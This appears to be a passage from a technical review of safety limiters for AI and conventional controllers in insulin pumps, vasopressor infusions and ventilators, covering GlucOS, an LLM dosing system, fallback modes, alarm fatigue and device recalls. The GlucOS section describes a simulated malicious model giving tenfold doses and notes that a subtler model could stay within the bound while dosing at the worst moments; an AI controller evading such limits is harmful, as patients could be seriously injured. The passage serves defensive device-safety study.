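The theorem covers any patient whose constants fall within stated ranges, so the device doesn't have to measure them for each person. It needs only the patient's fasting glucose. But it also assumes that:

- the three equations describe the patient's body correctly
- food never adds glucose faster than a known maximum, and nothing outside the equations removes glucose
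- the estimates of glucose, insulin action and insulin in the blood stay within known error bounds
- all three quantities start within their permitted ranges.

Some of these assumptions routinely fail in real patients. In the equations, insulin from the pump enters the blood immediately, but real pumps deliver it under the skin, where it takes hours to absorb. Singh and colleagues leave this delay, and the delay in sensor readings, to future work. Exercise also removes glucose in a way that the equations don't include. The proof assumes that errors always stay within their bounds, which are set at three standard deviations. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, an estimate would fall outside its bounds about once in 370 readings, or every 31 hours with readings every five minutes.

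The guarantee depends on the equations used to model the patient. Singh and colleagues ran 300 three-day simulations with the same three equations, varying the patients' constants by up to 30%, the timing and size of meals, or both, and glucose always stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They then tested the unchanged method on a more detailed simulator with 13 equations and six virtual patients. With three unannounced meals a day, time in range averaged 93.4%, and all six patients went above 180 but none went below 70. The method still performed well, but the guarantee no longer applied, and Singh and colleagues describe extending the proof to the larger model as an open problem.

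The safety tube is a complete controller and doesn't check commands from an AI. A designer could still use it as the simple controller in a Simplex design, letting a neural network dose until the patient nears the edge of the safe region. The switching logic would then have to monitor more than glucose. A patient at 120 mg/dL may already be outside the region if the network's doses have left too much insulin in the blood, and the proof doesn't cover patients who start outside it.

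### GlucOS: limiting how far the AI can run ahead

In GlucOS, a system by Venugopalan and colleagues, the limiter does not use the learned forecast. The system runs two controllers side by side. One is a neural network that predicts the patient's future state and can dose before glucose rises. It builds on the meal detection network that Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues tested in people. The other, which Venugopalan and colleagues call the reactive safe model, is a proportional-integral-derivative controller that responds only to sensor readings and recorded insulin doses.

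The design assumes that every correct insulin algorithm delivers the same total over a long enough period, because the total depends on how much glucose the body has to absorb. A good prediction changes only the timing of the insulin. The limiter therefore lets the network deliver a limited amount of insulin early. Every five minutes, it adds up the differences between the network's doses and the reactive model's over the past three hours. The network's total may exceed the reactive model's by up to three hours' worth of background insulin.

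For someone whose basal rate is 1 unit an hour, the allowance is 3 units. Suppose the network has already used 2.9 units. The reactive model now calculates a dose of 0.08 units, and the network calculates 0.50. Only 0.10 units of the allowance remain, so the pump delivers about 0.18.

If the network predicts a meal that never comes, the pump can make up for the extra insulin by withholding basal insulin over the next three hours, but the person may still have low glucose in the meantime. Three units can lower glucose by 150 mg/dL in someone with a correction factor of 50, and much of that fall can happen before withholding basal insulin makes a difference. The bound limits the overdose but doesn't guarantee that glucose will stay above 70 mg/dL.

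Venugopalan and colleagues first tested the bound on 21 virtual patients. The table gives the average time in range.

| Virtual patients | Reactive model alone | Network without bounds | Network within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| Adolescents | 82.0% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
| Children | 77.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |

The bound cost adults and children little, but in adolescents it removed nearly all of the network's advantage over the reactive model.

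They then simulated a malicious model that gave ten times the network's dose. Without the bound, the virtual patients spent all their time below 70 mg/dL, which would probably have killed real people. With the bound, they spent 78.2% of the time in range, compared with 88.4% under the unaltered network. Venugopalan and colleagues had aimed for less than 4% of the time in hypoglycemia, but they report only time in range for this attack. The other 21.8% could be low glucose, high glucose or both, so the published average doesn't show whether the system met that goal. The attack was also extreme, and a subtler model could stay within the bound while giving as much as it allows at the worst possible moments.

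A dose limit doesn't protect the patient if other software then sends the dose twice. GlucOS therefore also checks the messages sent to the pump by its driver, the software that translates commands for the hardware. To test this, the researchers attached an insulin pump to a stuffed animal and altered the driver so that it added, dropped and changed commands. The check caught every change, and it raised no false alarms during a week of normal use by a person.

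### Checking the prediction against the patient

Every shield depends on an estimate of how the patient responds to insulin, and GlucOS tests that estimate continuously. It compares the actual change in glucose with the change predicted from the insulin delivered. If glucose falls slightly faster than predicted, the system raises its glucose target by up to 10 mg/dL. If the difference reaches 30 mg/dL an hour, it stops insulin. If the difference lasts for more than two hours, it alerts the user and switches to manual dosing.

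This check can detect the effects of factors that the dosing software has no data on, such as exercise or an infusion site that has hit a vein. It is less reliable at catching false sensor readings, because both sides of the comparison use the sensor. GlucOS assumes that the glucose sensor, the pump hardware and the phone's operating system work correctly.

In one person's data over 90 days, such estimates were off by at least 30 mg/dL an hour for 9.0% of the time. Errors this large lasted half an hour or more on 49 occasions but never longer than 65 minutes, so the system never had to switch to manual dosing. The researchers reviewed one week with the user and found that exercise explained all five of that week's longer episodes. A predictive shield whose forecast ignores exercise would approve too much insulin at these times.

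Seven people used GlucOS, but only this one received insulin from it. The other six, all students, used its warnings of approaching low glucose for two months. Their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, but this is not evidence about the dose limiter.

The closed-loop user spent about two months with the reactive model and then changed to the bounded network. In the one week of network data that Venugopalan and colleagues report, time in range rose from 96.3% to 97.2%, and time below 70 mg/dL fell from 0.67% to zero. The pump followed the network's command 39.9% of the time and the reactive model's 27.1%, and the two agreed the rest of the time. The limiter intervened in more than a quarter of cycles even though nobody had tampered with the network. This unrandomized week in one person shows that the design can run in daily life, but the evidence that it stops a dangerous model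 comes only from simulation.

### A language model behind fixed rules

Sarkar's system, LLM-T1D, uses fixed rules to check doses from a language model. Sarkar first trained a controller by reinforcement learning on simulated patients. A program then turned the controller's inputs and doses into text, for example describing a glucose of 195 mg/dL as "rising rapidly". Sarkar used this text to train two small open language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to produce a dose and a written reason for it.

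Software extracts the dose and passes it to the deterministic safety layer, which applies the cap on insulin on board and the lockout for falling glucose. The system checks the written reason for contradictions but does not accept it as evidence that the dose is safe. If the model recommends a large dose and also writes that glucose is falling rapidly, a separate detector discards the dose, switches to a preset basal rate and alerts a person. This might catch an inconsistent answer, but the dose and the reason can agree when both are based on a mistaken estimate that glucose is rising.

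The table compares the better of the two language models with the controller it learned from and with a standard clinical dosing method. A failure means glucose fell below 40 mg/dL or rose above 600. Each age group had ten virtual patients.

| Virtual patients | Method | Told about meals | Time in range | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Standard method | Yes | 69.8% | 0.35% |
| Adults | Reinforcement learning | No | 69.1% | 2.79% |
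| Adults | LLaMA 3.1 8B | No | 73.5% | 1.60% |
| Adolescents | Standard method | Yes | 70.2% | 0.00% |
| Adolescents | Reinforcement learning | No | 63.7% | 4.93% |
| Adolescents | LLaMA 3.1 8B | No | 64.3% | 1.48% |

The language model failed less often than the controller it copied, but in adults it failed more than four times as often as the standard method. The standard method never failed in adolescents. The safety layer can only reduce or block insulin, so it can't prevent failures caused by too little insulin. The table doesn't separate very low glucose from very high glucose, or show how much of the improvement came from the safety layer rather than the language model.

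A note below Sarkar's results describes the data as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics", so it is also unclear whether every figure comes from an actual run of the system. Neither this study nor Li and colleagues' *DiabAgent* shows how a language model and its limiter would perform on a person.

### Neural networks in human trials

Human trials have tested neural networks more as controllers than as limiters. In 2024, Kovatchev and colleagues published a randomized crossover trial comparing a "neural-net artificial pancreas" with the model predictive controller whose doses they had trained it to reproduce. Glucose control was similar with the two.

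A network that imitates a known controller is easier to check than one that learns its own policy, because engineers can give the network and the controller the same data and compare their doses. Pryor and colleagues used such a network in a later trial of AIDANET, the system that six adults used for a week. In their review of the trial, Rodrigues and colleagues report that the network needs only 11 Kb of storage, compared with about 3,500 Kb for the previous version. A program that small could fit on a pump's processor. However, the comparison with the original algorithm covers only the situations in the data, and the network may give different doses in others.

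The six participants used AIDANET for one week and their usual commercial systems for another, in random order. Average glucose was 161 mg/dL with AIDANET and 168 mg/dL with usual care. When participants didn't announce meals, their glucose was in range 67.7% of the time, slightly below the 70% that the American Diabetes Association recommends. With a simplified meal bolus, it was in range 70.5% of the time. Time below 70 mg/dL was low, at 1.6%.

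Six people for a week amounts to 42 days of use. Even if the network had issued no dangerous commands in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one every 14 days, by the statistical rule of three. The limiter is meant to stop these rare commands, but researchers can't deliberately send them to a pump in a human trial to test it.

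## What the device does when a command is refused

When a limiter refuses a command, the patient still needs some therapy, so the designer must decide in advance what the device will deliver instead. The right choice depends on why the limiter refused the command, how quickly the patient would be harmed without therapy, and whether anyone is nearby to help.

### Six possible responses

| Response | When it suits | Main danger |
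|---|---|---|
| Reduce the command to the limit | The patient needs more therapy, but less than the controller asked for | If the command came from false data, the patient still gets the largest permitted dose |
| Reject the command | The command was for an extra dose, and background therapy continues without it | The patient needed part of the dose |
| Repeat the last accepted rate | The gap is short and the patient was stable | The patient's condition changes but the rate doesn't |
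| Switch to preset therapy | The problem lasts, and a setting exists that has worked for this patient | The preset is out of date |
| Stop | Too much therapy is more dangerous than none | The stop lasts too long |
| Call a person | Someone can arrive, understand the problem and act in time | Nobody answers, or help comes too late |

One device may need several of these responses. In the earlier worked example, the person has a glucose reading of 260 mg/dL and a cap of 0.33 units per cycle. If the controller commands 0.5 units, reducing the dose to 0.33 makes sense because the person needs insulin. If it commands 400 units, it has probably malfunctioned, and its output no longer justifies giving even the maximum dose. A designer could have the limiter reduce commands of up to 5 units and reject anything larger, leaving the scheduled basal rate running.

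Sometimes the limiter has to raise a commanded value. If a controller commands a ventilator to deliver breaths of 50 milliliters to an adult who needs about 400, the limiter should substitute the smallest permitted breath, because the patient can't go without a breath.

After refusing a command, a device can repeat the previous infusion rate but not a bolus, and even repeating the rate is safe only briefly. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about blood pressure readings. Reusing the last reading may be acceptable during a very short gap in the data, but during a longer one the loop can look stable while the patient's pressure is changing.

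### Why stopping is not always safe

Someone whose pump stops delivering insulin usually has hours before ketoacidosis develops, but a patient who depends on norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has minutes. *Incidence of hypotension according to the discontinuation order of vasopressors* (Freebairn and Hollander, 2019) gives the drug's half-life as 2 to 6.8 minutes. At that rate, the amount in the blood would have fallen by 40% to 82% five minutes after the pump stops.

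Even routine interruptions to an infusion can destabilize a patient's circulation. Nurses replace norepinephrine syringes several times a day, and *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps* cites reports of instability in up to a third of pump changeovers for such drugs. Using two syringe pumps instead of one makes the infusion more continuous. A closed-loop system may also need a second pump, because no software response helps when the only pump has failed.

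After refusing a vasopressor command, a device should usually hold the last accepted rate and alert a nurse at once. For systems that measure blood pressure with an inflatable cuff, Felippe and colleagues recommend alerting the clinician when two consecutive measurements are missing. With one reading a minute, the alert would come after about two minutes.

A ventilator has to keep delivering breaths to a patient who can't breathe unaided. If the limiter refuses a command to change the oxygen level or breath size, the ventilator can continue with the last settings a clinician approved. If the machine itself fails, staff must ventilate the patient by hand with a resuscitation bag.

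In all three therapies, the device can stop automatic control without stopping treatment. When a software defect affected some Tandem insulin pumps, the recall instructions in an FDA record were to turn off the automatic dosing feature, Control-IQ+, immediately. People could keep using the pump, which would deliver insulin according to their programmed profile.

### Fallback modes

Reducing or rejecting a command affects only one control cycle. If the problem persists, the device needs a fallback mode, the predefined therapy it switches to when automatic control cannot continue safely. The FDA takes its definition of fallback mode from IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for closed-loop controllers in medical devices. Under this definition, a device enters fallback mode when it stops operating because it has detected a fault.

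A working controller may reach its limit after a large meal, so a refused command does not necessarily indicate a fault. The designer has to specify when refusals end automatic control, for example after three in a row or after a single command for an impossible dose.

In an FDA example, a drug pump that loses its sensor notifies the user and continues to deliver the drug at a predetermined level. Insulin systems work in a similar way. In the trial protocol *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, the pump starts preprogrammed insulin delivery within 30 minutes of losing glucose readings. If the closed loop fails for another reason and readings are still available, the pump's own low-glucose suspension can stop delivery.

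All existing closed-loop insulin systems fall back on the wearer's preset basal rate after a system failure, according to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*. A preset that is 0.3 units an hour too high adds 2.4 units over an eight-hour night, enough to lower glucose by 120 mg/dL in someone with a correction factor of 50. Automatic control can hide such an error for months by correcting for it every few minutes. A device could compare the preset with the insulin it has delivered in recent weeks and prompt the wearer to review the preset if the two differ.

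Designers should expect patients to spend time in fallback mode. Felippe and colleagues describe an early closed-loop vasopressor study in which monitoring failures interrupted automatic control in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because shivering disturbed the blood pressure measurements.

### Giving a person time to take over

Some fallback modes keep the patient safe only until a person takes over. For these, the FDA asks manufacturers to consider the user's reaction time, training and access to the device's controls. The fallback has to last long enough for someone to notice the alarm, reach the patient, understand the problem and change the therapy, and for the change to take effect.

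When a device refuses a vasopressor command, the patient depends on its fallback until a clinician's correction takes effect. Felippe and colleagues report that clinicians who adjust these drugs by hand typically take more than two minutes to respond to low blood pressure, and that a change in the norepinephrine rate takes another three to five minutes to work. If the nurse also needs a minute to read the screen and reprogram the pump, the fallback has to be safe for at least six to eight minutes. At home, an insulin user may sleep through an alarm, so the fallback has to be safe until morning.

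The person taking over also needs to know what the device has been doing. The FDA recommends that a drug pump leaving automatic mode show why it switched, how much drug it gave in that mode, the patient's recent vital signs and how to resolve the problem. It should also show the current mode. A nurse who sees only "automatic control off" can't tell whether the pump has stopped or is still running at the last rate. If she wrongly assumes it has stopped and starts a second infusion, the patient receives both infusions.

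An insulin pump could notify its wearer that sensor readings stopped at 2:10 a.m., basal insulin is running at 1 unit an hour, 1.2 units are still active, and a finger-stick test is due. The FDA also advises that fallback mode should not make it harder for the user to take over safely, as a locked screen or a long series of menus could.

### Telling the controller what the patient received

The controller needs a signal when the limiter has cut its command. Many conventional controllers have an integral term, which adds up the difference between the target and the patient's readings over time. The longer a reading stays below target, the more therapy the controller requests. Felippe and colleagues warn that the sum can keep growing while the pump is at its limit or readings are missing, a problem called integral windup.

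Suppose a nurse lets a controller raise a vasopressor to at most 0.12 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The current rate is 0.10, and the patient's blood pressure is 10 mmHg below target. At that distance, the integral term adds 0.01 to the command every minute. Ignoring the controller's other terms, windup would develop as follows:

1. After two minutes, the command reaches the limit of 0.12.
2. The patient is bleeding, so the pressure stays low for another 20 minutes. The command climbs to 0.32, but the pump still delivers 0.12.
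3. Fluids raise the pressure to 10 mmHg above target. The command now falls by 0.01 a minute and takes 20 minutes to return to 0.12. Throughout that time, the pump gives the maximum rate to a patient whose pressure is too high.

If the limiter reports the delivered rate, the controller can stop adding to the sum once it reaches the limit. When the pressure rises above target, the rate then starts to fall within the first minute. Another method feeds the difference between the delivered and commanded rates back into the integral term:

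```
change per minute = gain × error + (delivered − commanded) / T
```

Here the error is the target minus the reading, and T sets how quickly the correction acts. If T is one minute, the command in the example would settle at about 0.13 instead of climbing to 0.32.

A controller that tracks insulin on board can make the opposite mistake. In the worked example, the limiter cut a request for 5 units to 0.33. If the controller records the full 5 units, it counts 4.67 units that never entered the body and may withhold insulin for hours while glucose stays high.

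A learning controller can carry the error into later doses. Suppose it commands 4 units of insulin, the limiter cuts the dose to 1, and glucose falls by 50 mg/dL. A controller that trains on the commanded dose would estimate that one unit lowers glucose by 12.5 mg/dL instead of 50, and might command four times the insulin needed next time. Training may also reinforce the 4-unit command, although the patient did well only because the limiter reduced it.

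One remedy is to exclude suspect data. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* recommends flagging corrupted data and leaving it out of updates in digital health programs that learn when to send prompts. For dosing, discarding every reduced command would remove many periods of very high glucose, when the controller most needs to learn. Recording both the commanded and the delivered dose is better. The controller can then learn from the delivered dose how the body responds, and from the refusal which commands to avoid, as in Phan and colleagues' design.

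### Warning when delivery stays at its limit

Feedback prevents windup, but the patient may still need more therapy than the limit allows, so the FDA recommends a warning when delivery stays at its maximum for too long. The time allowed before the warning depends on how fast the therapy works. Norepinephrine acts within about five minutes, so if a patient's blood pressure is still low after ten minutes at the maximum, something may be wrong. Insulin acts much more slowly, so high glucose after ten minutes at the maximum is normal.

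The timer should cover every limit that restricts the dose. In the worked example, the rate cap applies for about 36 minutes, and then the limit on insulin on board allows only the basal rate. If the timer tracked only the rate cap, it would reset just as the limiter became stricter.

The FDA also recommends a warning as the device approaches its safe operating limits. If the maximum vasopressor rate is 0.12, an alert at 0.11 could give a nurse time to look for bleeding before the controller can no longer raise the rate.

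A device can also end automatic control after a long period without success. According to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner*, Omnipod 5 returns to manual mode when the user's glucose has been high for a set time. This protects someone whose sensor reads falsely high, because the algorithm stops adding insulin. But if the reading is correct, the preset rate in manual mode may deliver too little insulin, so the user still has to find out why their glucose is high.

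### The Tandem Mobi recall

A protective function can also cause harm by stopping therapy that was working. In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps, which could report a blockage when insulin was flowing normally. The error was in the detection of blockages, not in the algorithm that computes doses, so this was not an AI fault.

A pump that detected a blockage, real or false, suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed therapy. By October 28, 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem, according to Newsroom America's report of the FDA announcement, *FDA* (2026). Calculating an injury rate would also require the number of people who used the affected pumps. The FDA placed the recall in Class I, its most serious category, as Recall Atlas' copy of the agency's record, *Tandem Mobi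 Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026), also shows. Tandem recommended removing the affected pumps from use and sent updated instructions to users of all other Mobi pumps.

Suspending delivery is reasonable when the tubing is blocked. Pressure can build up behind the blockage and release a surge of insulin when it clears, and a pump that keeps pushing may count insulin as delivered when the wearer has not received it. But if the alarm is false, the suspension cuts off insulin that would have reached the wearer. Someone with a basal rate of 1 unit an hour who sleeps through the alarm for six hours misses 6 units. Medtronic's low-glucose suspension, by contrast, ends after two hours at most.

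A pump can't safely ignore a possible blockage just because two hours have passed. But it could push a very small amount of insulin after a few minutes and measure the pressure again. If the pressure stayed normal, the pump could resume basal delivery and still prompt the wearer to check the tubing. The designer would have to show that these retries don't build up a dangerous dose behind a real blockage.

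Two earlier Tandem recalls, in 2025, involved parts that alert the wearer. In one, the FDA reported that Mobi software could wrongly detect a failure of the pump's vibration motor. The resulting malfunction could stop insulin delivery. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* reports more than 17,700 affected devices, with four serious injuries and no deaths by early November. In the other recall, a speaker problem in some t:slim X2 pumps could silence audible alerts and stop insulin delivery, according to Recall Atlas.

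If an insulin pump can't sound an alarm but can still deliver insulin accurately, continuing the basal rate and sending a warning to the wearer's phone may be safer than stopping the pump. The wearer might miss a later fault if the pump keeps running, but stopping it creates an urgent problem that the wearer has fewer ways to notice without an alarm.

### Alerts that staff override

Data from hospital infusion pumps show how often people dismiss warnings. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The table covers infusions that staff programmed with the drug library. The last column shows the source of the cases that the researchers count as reprogramming.

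| Alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Overridden | Share of all reprogramming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible | 68.0% |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| Large change in rate | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |

Hard limits produced the fewest alerts but most of the reprogramming, partly because the researchers counted every hard-limit alert as reprogramming. Staff could also respond to a hard limit by leaving the drug library and programming the pump without its limits. About 4% of all infusions ran in this basic mode, but the data don't show how many of them followed a refused dose.

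An override may be justified. A nurse deliberately raising a vasopressor, for example, expects a warning about a large change in rate. Souza and colleagues had no information on the drugs involved or on whether each override was appropriate. They all work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps, and their data come from a single pump platform. Even so, at the average alert rate, a hospital with the median of 223 infusions a day would see roughly 74 alerts daily, and staff would dismiss nearly all of them. They may then also dismiss the rare alert that matters, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

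Hospitals can reduce alerts by revising their limits. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* describes a study in which the alert rate fell from about 4% to 1.16% within three months of introducing new pumps. Fewer alerts are an improvement only if the limits still catch dangerous errors. To check this, *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* studied errors reported in a neonatal intensive care unit, then tested proposed soft limits by programming pumps with correct rates and with rates 2, 5 and 10 times too high.

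The drug library also has to suit staff's work. In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, nurses ran 11% to 16% of infusions without the library's protection. Staff said this was because the library offered too few of the intravenous fluids they used. If a closed-loop device's limits often get in the way, people may similarly switch off automatic control, and the limiter with it.

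These hospital alerts concerned doses that people had programmed, so staff might override alerts about an AI's commands more or less often. But override rates above 90% are a strong reason not to make a soft limit the main protection against a faulty controller.

The limiter also shouldn't raise an alarm every time it acts. In the week of GlucOS data described earlier, it overrode the neural network about 78 times a day. If each override set off an alert, the wearer would learn to ignore them. It would be better to handle overrides silently and alert the wearer only when they need to do something, such as when delivery stays at its limit, the device enters fallback mode or insulin stops. The pump can log the other refusals so that the clinic can see whether the limits need changing.

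## Harmful commands that stay within the limits

A limiter blocks only commands that break one of its rules, so some commands that harm the patient still get through. Tighter rules can stop more of them, but no limit can stop them all without also blocking doses that patients need.

### Why some harm has to get through

The same dose can be right for a patient at one moment and dangerous at another. Eight units of insulin may suit a large dinner, but without the dinner they are enough to lower glucose by 400 mg/dL in someone whose correction factor is 50 mg/dL per unit. A fixed limit has to be at least 8 units to allow the dinner dose, so it also permits that dose at 3 a.m., when the patient is asleep and not eating.

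A limiter with more information can do better. If it has a record of announced meals, for example, it can permit 8 units only when the person is about to eat. But two people in different states can still produce the same inputs, and the same limit then applies to both. For any given inputs, let N be the largest dose that a person with those inputs might need, and H the smallest dose that would harm such a person. The limit must be at least N to permit every needed dose and below H to block every harmful one, which is possible only if N is smaller than H.

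N is often larger when the glucose sensor can fail. For example, two people might each have a target of 110 mg/dL, a correction factor of 50, no insulin on board and a sensor reading of 190. One is at 190 and needs 1.6 units. The other is at 110 with a faulty sensor, and anything above 0.8 units will take them below 70. A limit of 1.6 units endangers the person with the faulty sensor, while a limit of 0.8 undertreats the person whose reading is right. A more sophisticated limiter would have the same problem, because its inputs are the same for both people.

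### A sensor that reads too high

The insulin-on-board rule described earlier permits the full 1.6 units. For the person with the faulty sensor, the dose goes through as follows:

1. True glucose is 110 mg/dL, exactly on target, but the sensor reads 190.
2. The controller commands (190 − 110) ÷ 50, or 1.6 units.
3. The limiter does the same calculation from the same reading and permits 1.6 units.
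4. The insulin lowers glucose by 1.6 × 50, or 80 mg/dL, to about 30.

That is severe hypoglycemia. The real fall might be smaller, because the body releases hormones that raise glucose and the person might eat, but neither the controller nor the limiter has done anything to reduce it.

The result doesn't depend on the numbers in this example:

```
permitted dose = (true glucose + sensor error − target) ÷ correction factor
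final glucose  = true glucose − permitted dose × correction factor
               = target − sensor error
```

The true glucose and the correction factor cancel out, so the person ends up below the target by the amount the sensor reads too high. With a target of 110 mg/dL, an error of 20 leaves the person at 90, and an error of 40 leaves them at 70. Raising the target to 130 would leave the person in the example at 50 instead of 30, but everyone with a working sensor would run 20 mg/dL higher.

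If the error persists, the display gives no warning either. When true glucose is 30, the sensor reads 110, which looks like perfect control. A function that suspends insulin at a reading of 70 would not act, because the sensor would read 70 only if true glucose were below zero. A predictive shield that starts its forecast from the false reading would also approve the dose. The rate cap from the earlier example would spread the 1.6 units over about 35 minutes, which helps only if the sensor recovers in that time.

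Other closed loops have the same weakness, and some can't measure the variable they are meant to control. The FDA gives the example of a device that delivers oxygen to newborns. It is meant to control the oxygen saturation of arterial blood but may have to rely on a pulse oximeter, which estimates saturation through the skin. If the oximeter reads 3 points too high, a controller that holds the reading at 92% keeps the baby's actual saturation at 89%. Oximeters can also be less accurate at low saturations, where errors matter most. For anesthesia guided by brain activity, the FDA lists other drugs, movement and electrical surgical tools as sources of error.

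### The Abbott sensor recall

A sensor that reads too low leads to too little insulin. On November 24, 2025, Abbott Diabetes Care wrote to customers about this fault in certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus sensors. It affected about 3 million sensors, according to Powers Health's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* (2025). The FDA warns in its *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* notice that false low readings over an extended period may lead people to eat too many carbohydrates, or to skip or delay insulin.

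Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem by November 14, 2025, according to the FDA's first alert. By January 7, 2026, reported injuries had risen to 860, with no further deaths. About 60 of the injuries reported by early December, and none of the deaths, occurred in the United States. In February 2026 the FDA classified the recall as Class I.

The notice describes decisions made by people. It includes instructions for those who use the sensor with a connected insulin device, but it doesn't specify how many of the injured wore a pump that doses automatically. An automatic system would have no better information than the people making those decisions. If true glucose is 225 and the sensor reads 65, the controller stops insulin, and a low-glucose suspension meant to protect the wearer would also stop it.

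### Hours without insulin

An insulin controller can harm a patient by withholding insulin for hours, and a limiter that checks only for excessive doses will not block the zero commands. A false low glucose reading could cause this, as could a software fault that outputs zero when a calculation fails. A learned controller might also withhold too much insulin if its training penalized low glucose far more heavily than high glucose.

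A person whose pump stops has about 21% of their usual background insulin left after two hours, 8% after three and 3% after four, according to the formula for insulin on board given earlier with a four-hour duration setting. Someone who falls asleep at 11 p.m. as delivery stops would have almost none from 3 a.m. until they woke.

### Small errors that repeat

An error too small to notice in one command can do serious harm if repeated overnight. Suppose a controller gives 0.05 units too much every five minutes to someone whose basal rate is 1 unit an hour. Each dose is about 0.13 units, well below the cap of 0.33 in the worked example. The insulin wears off almost as fast as the controller delivers it, so the extra insulin on board levels off at about 1 unit and never reaches a fixed limit of 3 units. But over eight hours the person receives 4.8 extra units, enough to lower glucose by 240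 mg/dL.

If the glucose reading was accurate, the rule that ties insulin on board to glucose would stop this bias once the reading fell to the target, but it would not prevent a bias toward too little insulin. A controller that consistently gives 10% less insulin than the person needs may raise their average glucose for months without triggering anything.

A controller can also make a patient's blood pressure oscillate while staying within every limit. Suppose a nurse lets a controller move a vasopressor between 0.08 and 0.12 micrograms per kilogram per minute, in steps of at most 0.01 each minute. The patient's pressure is low, so the controller raises the rate from 0.08. The drug takes three to five minutes to act, and by then the rate has reached 0.12. The pressure overshoots, and the controller lowers the rate, again too late. The rate rises and falls about every eight minutes, and the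 patient's pressure follows.

The FDA recommends showing users how much therapy the device has delivered over time, partly so that they can spot harmful commands that stay within the limits. A limiter could also count how often the delivery rate switches between rising and falling. But pain, bleeding and changes in position also make blood pressure vary, so a strict limit on that count would interrupt a controller that is working properly.

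### The wrong patient, drug or target

A pump's limits apply to the drug named in its settings, which may not be the drug in its reservoir. Most pump insulin contains 100 units per milliliter. If someone fills the pump with insulin of twice that strength, the cap of 0.33 units lets through 0.67, and the limiter's estimate of insulin on board is half the true amount. The controller would eventually detect glucose falling faster than expected, but only after the insulin had entered the body.

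Mixing up patients has a similar effect. If a controller loads a 90-kilogram patient's record for someone who weighs 60 kilograms, every weight-based dose is 50% too high, but the displayed rate looks normal. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* notes that hospital pumps rely on the user to enter the right information and connect the infusion to the right patient.

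People catch some of these mistakes. In *The impact of traditional and smart pump infusion technology*, Trbovich, Pinkney and colleagues (2010) had nurses give drugs in a simulated hospital ward with planted errors. The nurses corrected 60% of the wrong-drug errors. They did no better with a smart pump, which checks doses against a drug library, than with an ordinary one, and adding a barcode reader made no difference either.

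A controller can also work correctly toward the wrong target. If someone enters 180 mg/dL instead of 110, the system keeps glucose near 180, and a limiter that uses the same target allows no extra insulin to lower it. In intensive care, a mean blood pressure target of 65 mmHg suits many patients but may be too low for someone with long-standing high blood pressure. A device can limit the targets it accepts, but the range has to be wide enough for all patients, so it can include targets that are wrong for a particular patient.

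### What dose limits miss in hospitals

Errors with hospital infusion pumps give a rough idea of how many errors dose limits miss, although people, not AI, chose these doses. In 2003, Husch and colleagues had teams of nurses and pharmacists compare 426 running infusions at a Chicago hospital with the written orders. They found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong medications. The pumps were ordinary ones, but the researchers estimated that a stand-alone smart pump would have prevented only one of these errors, as *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* recounts.

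That one error was an underdose of heparin, which prevents blood clots. The pump was giving 200 units an hour when the order called for 1,300. The other wrong rates either had causes other than programming, such as an order nobody had written down, or were normal doses of the drug but wrong for that patient.

In a controlled trial published in 2005, Rothschild and colleagues switched the pumps' dose checks on and off in alternating periods for patients recovering from heart surgery. There were 2.41 serious medication errors per 100 patient-pump-days with the checks on and 2.03 with them off, a difference that could be due to chance. The checks may have shown no benefit partly because staff bypassed the drug library about 25% of the time.

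Later studies found many errors on pumps that already had limits. In Schnock and colleagues' *The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps* (2017), observers checked 1,164 infusions at 10 US hospitals and found at least one error in 60% of them. Many were breaches of hospital policy, such as missing labels, and only five errors were serious enough to call for extra monitoring or cause temporary harm. Apart from policy breaches, the most common errors were unauthorized medication, bypassing the pump's checks and wrong rates. Of these, a dose limit can catch only wrong rates that fall outside the permitted range.

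*Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (Lyons, Furniss and colleagues, 2018) compared smart pumps, which check doses against a drug library, with other pumps at 16 English hospital organizations. Across 2,008 infusions, the error rate was 10.3% with smart pumps and 10.8% with other pumps. Only 356 of the 640 smart-pump infusions (56%) ran with the library in use. The library had no suitable entry for a third of the 640, and staff sometimes skipped it even when it had one.

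These studies probably understate what limits achieve. The observers looked at infusions already running, so they could not count errors that limits had prevented. As Lyons and colleagues acknowledge, short observation periods also miss rare, severe errors, such as a tenfold overdose, which limits are best at catching. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* describes a two-year study in adult intensive care in which smart pumps reportedly prevented 1,136 errors, 74 of them among the most severe. Still, wrong rates may be a small share of medication errors. In the neonatal unit studied in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, they made up 21 of 601 reported errors.

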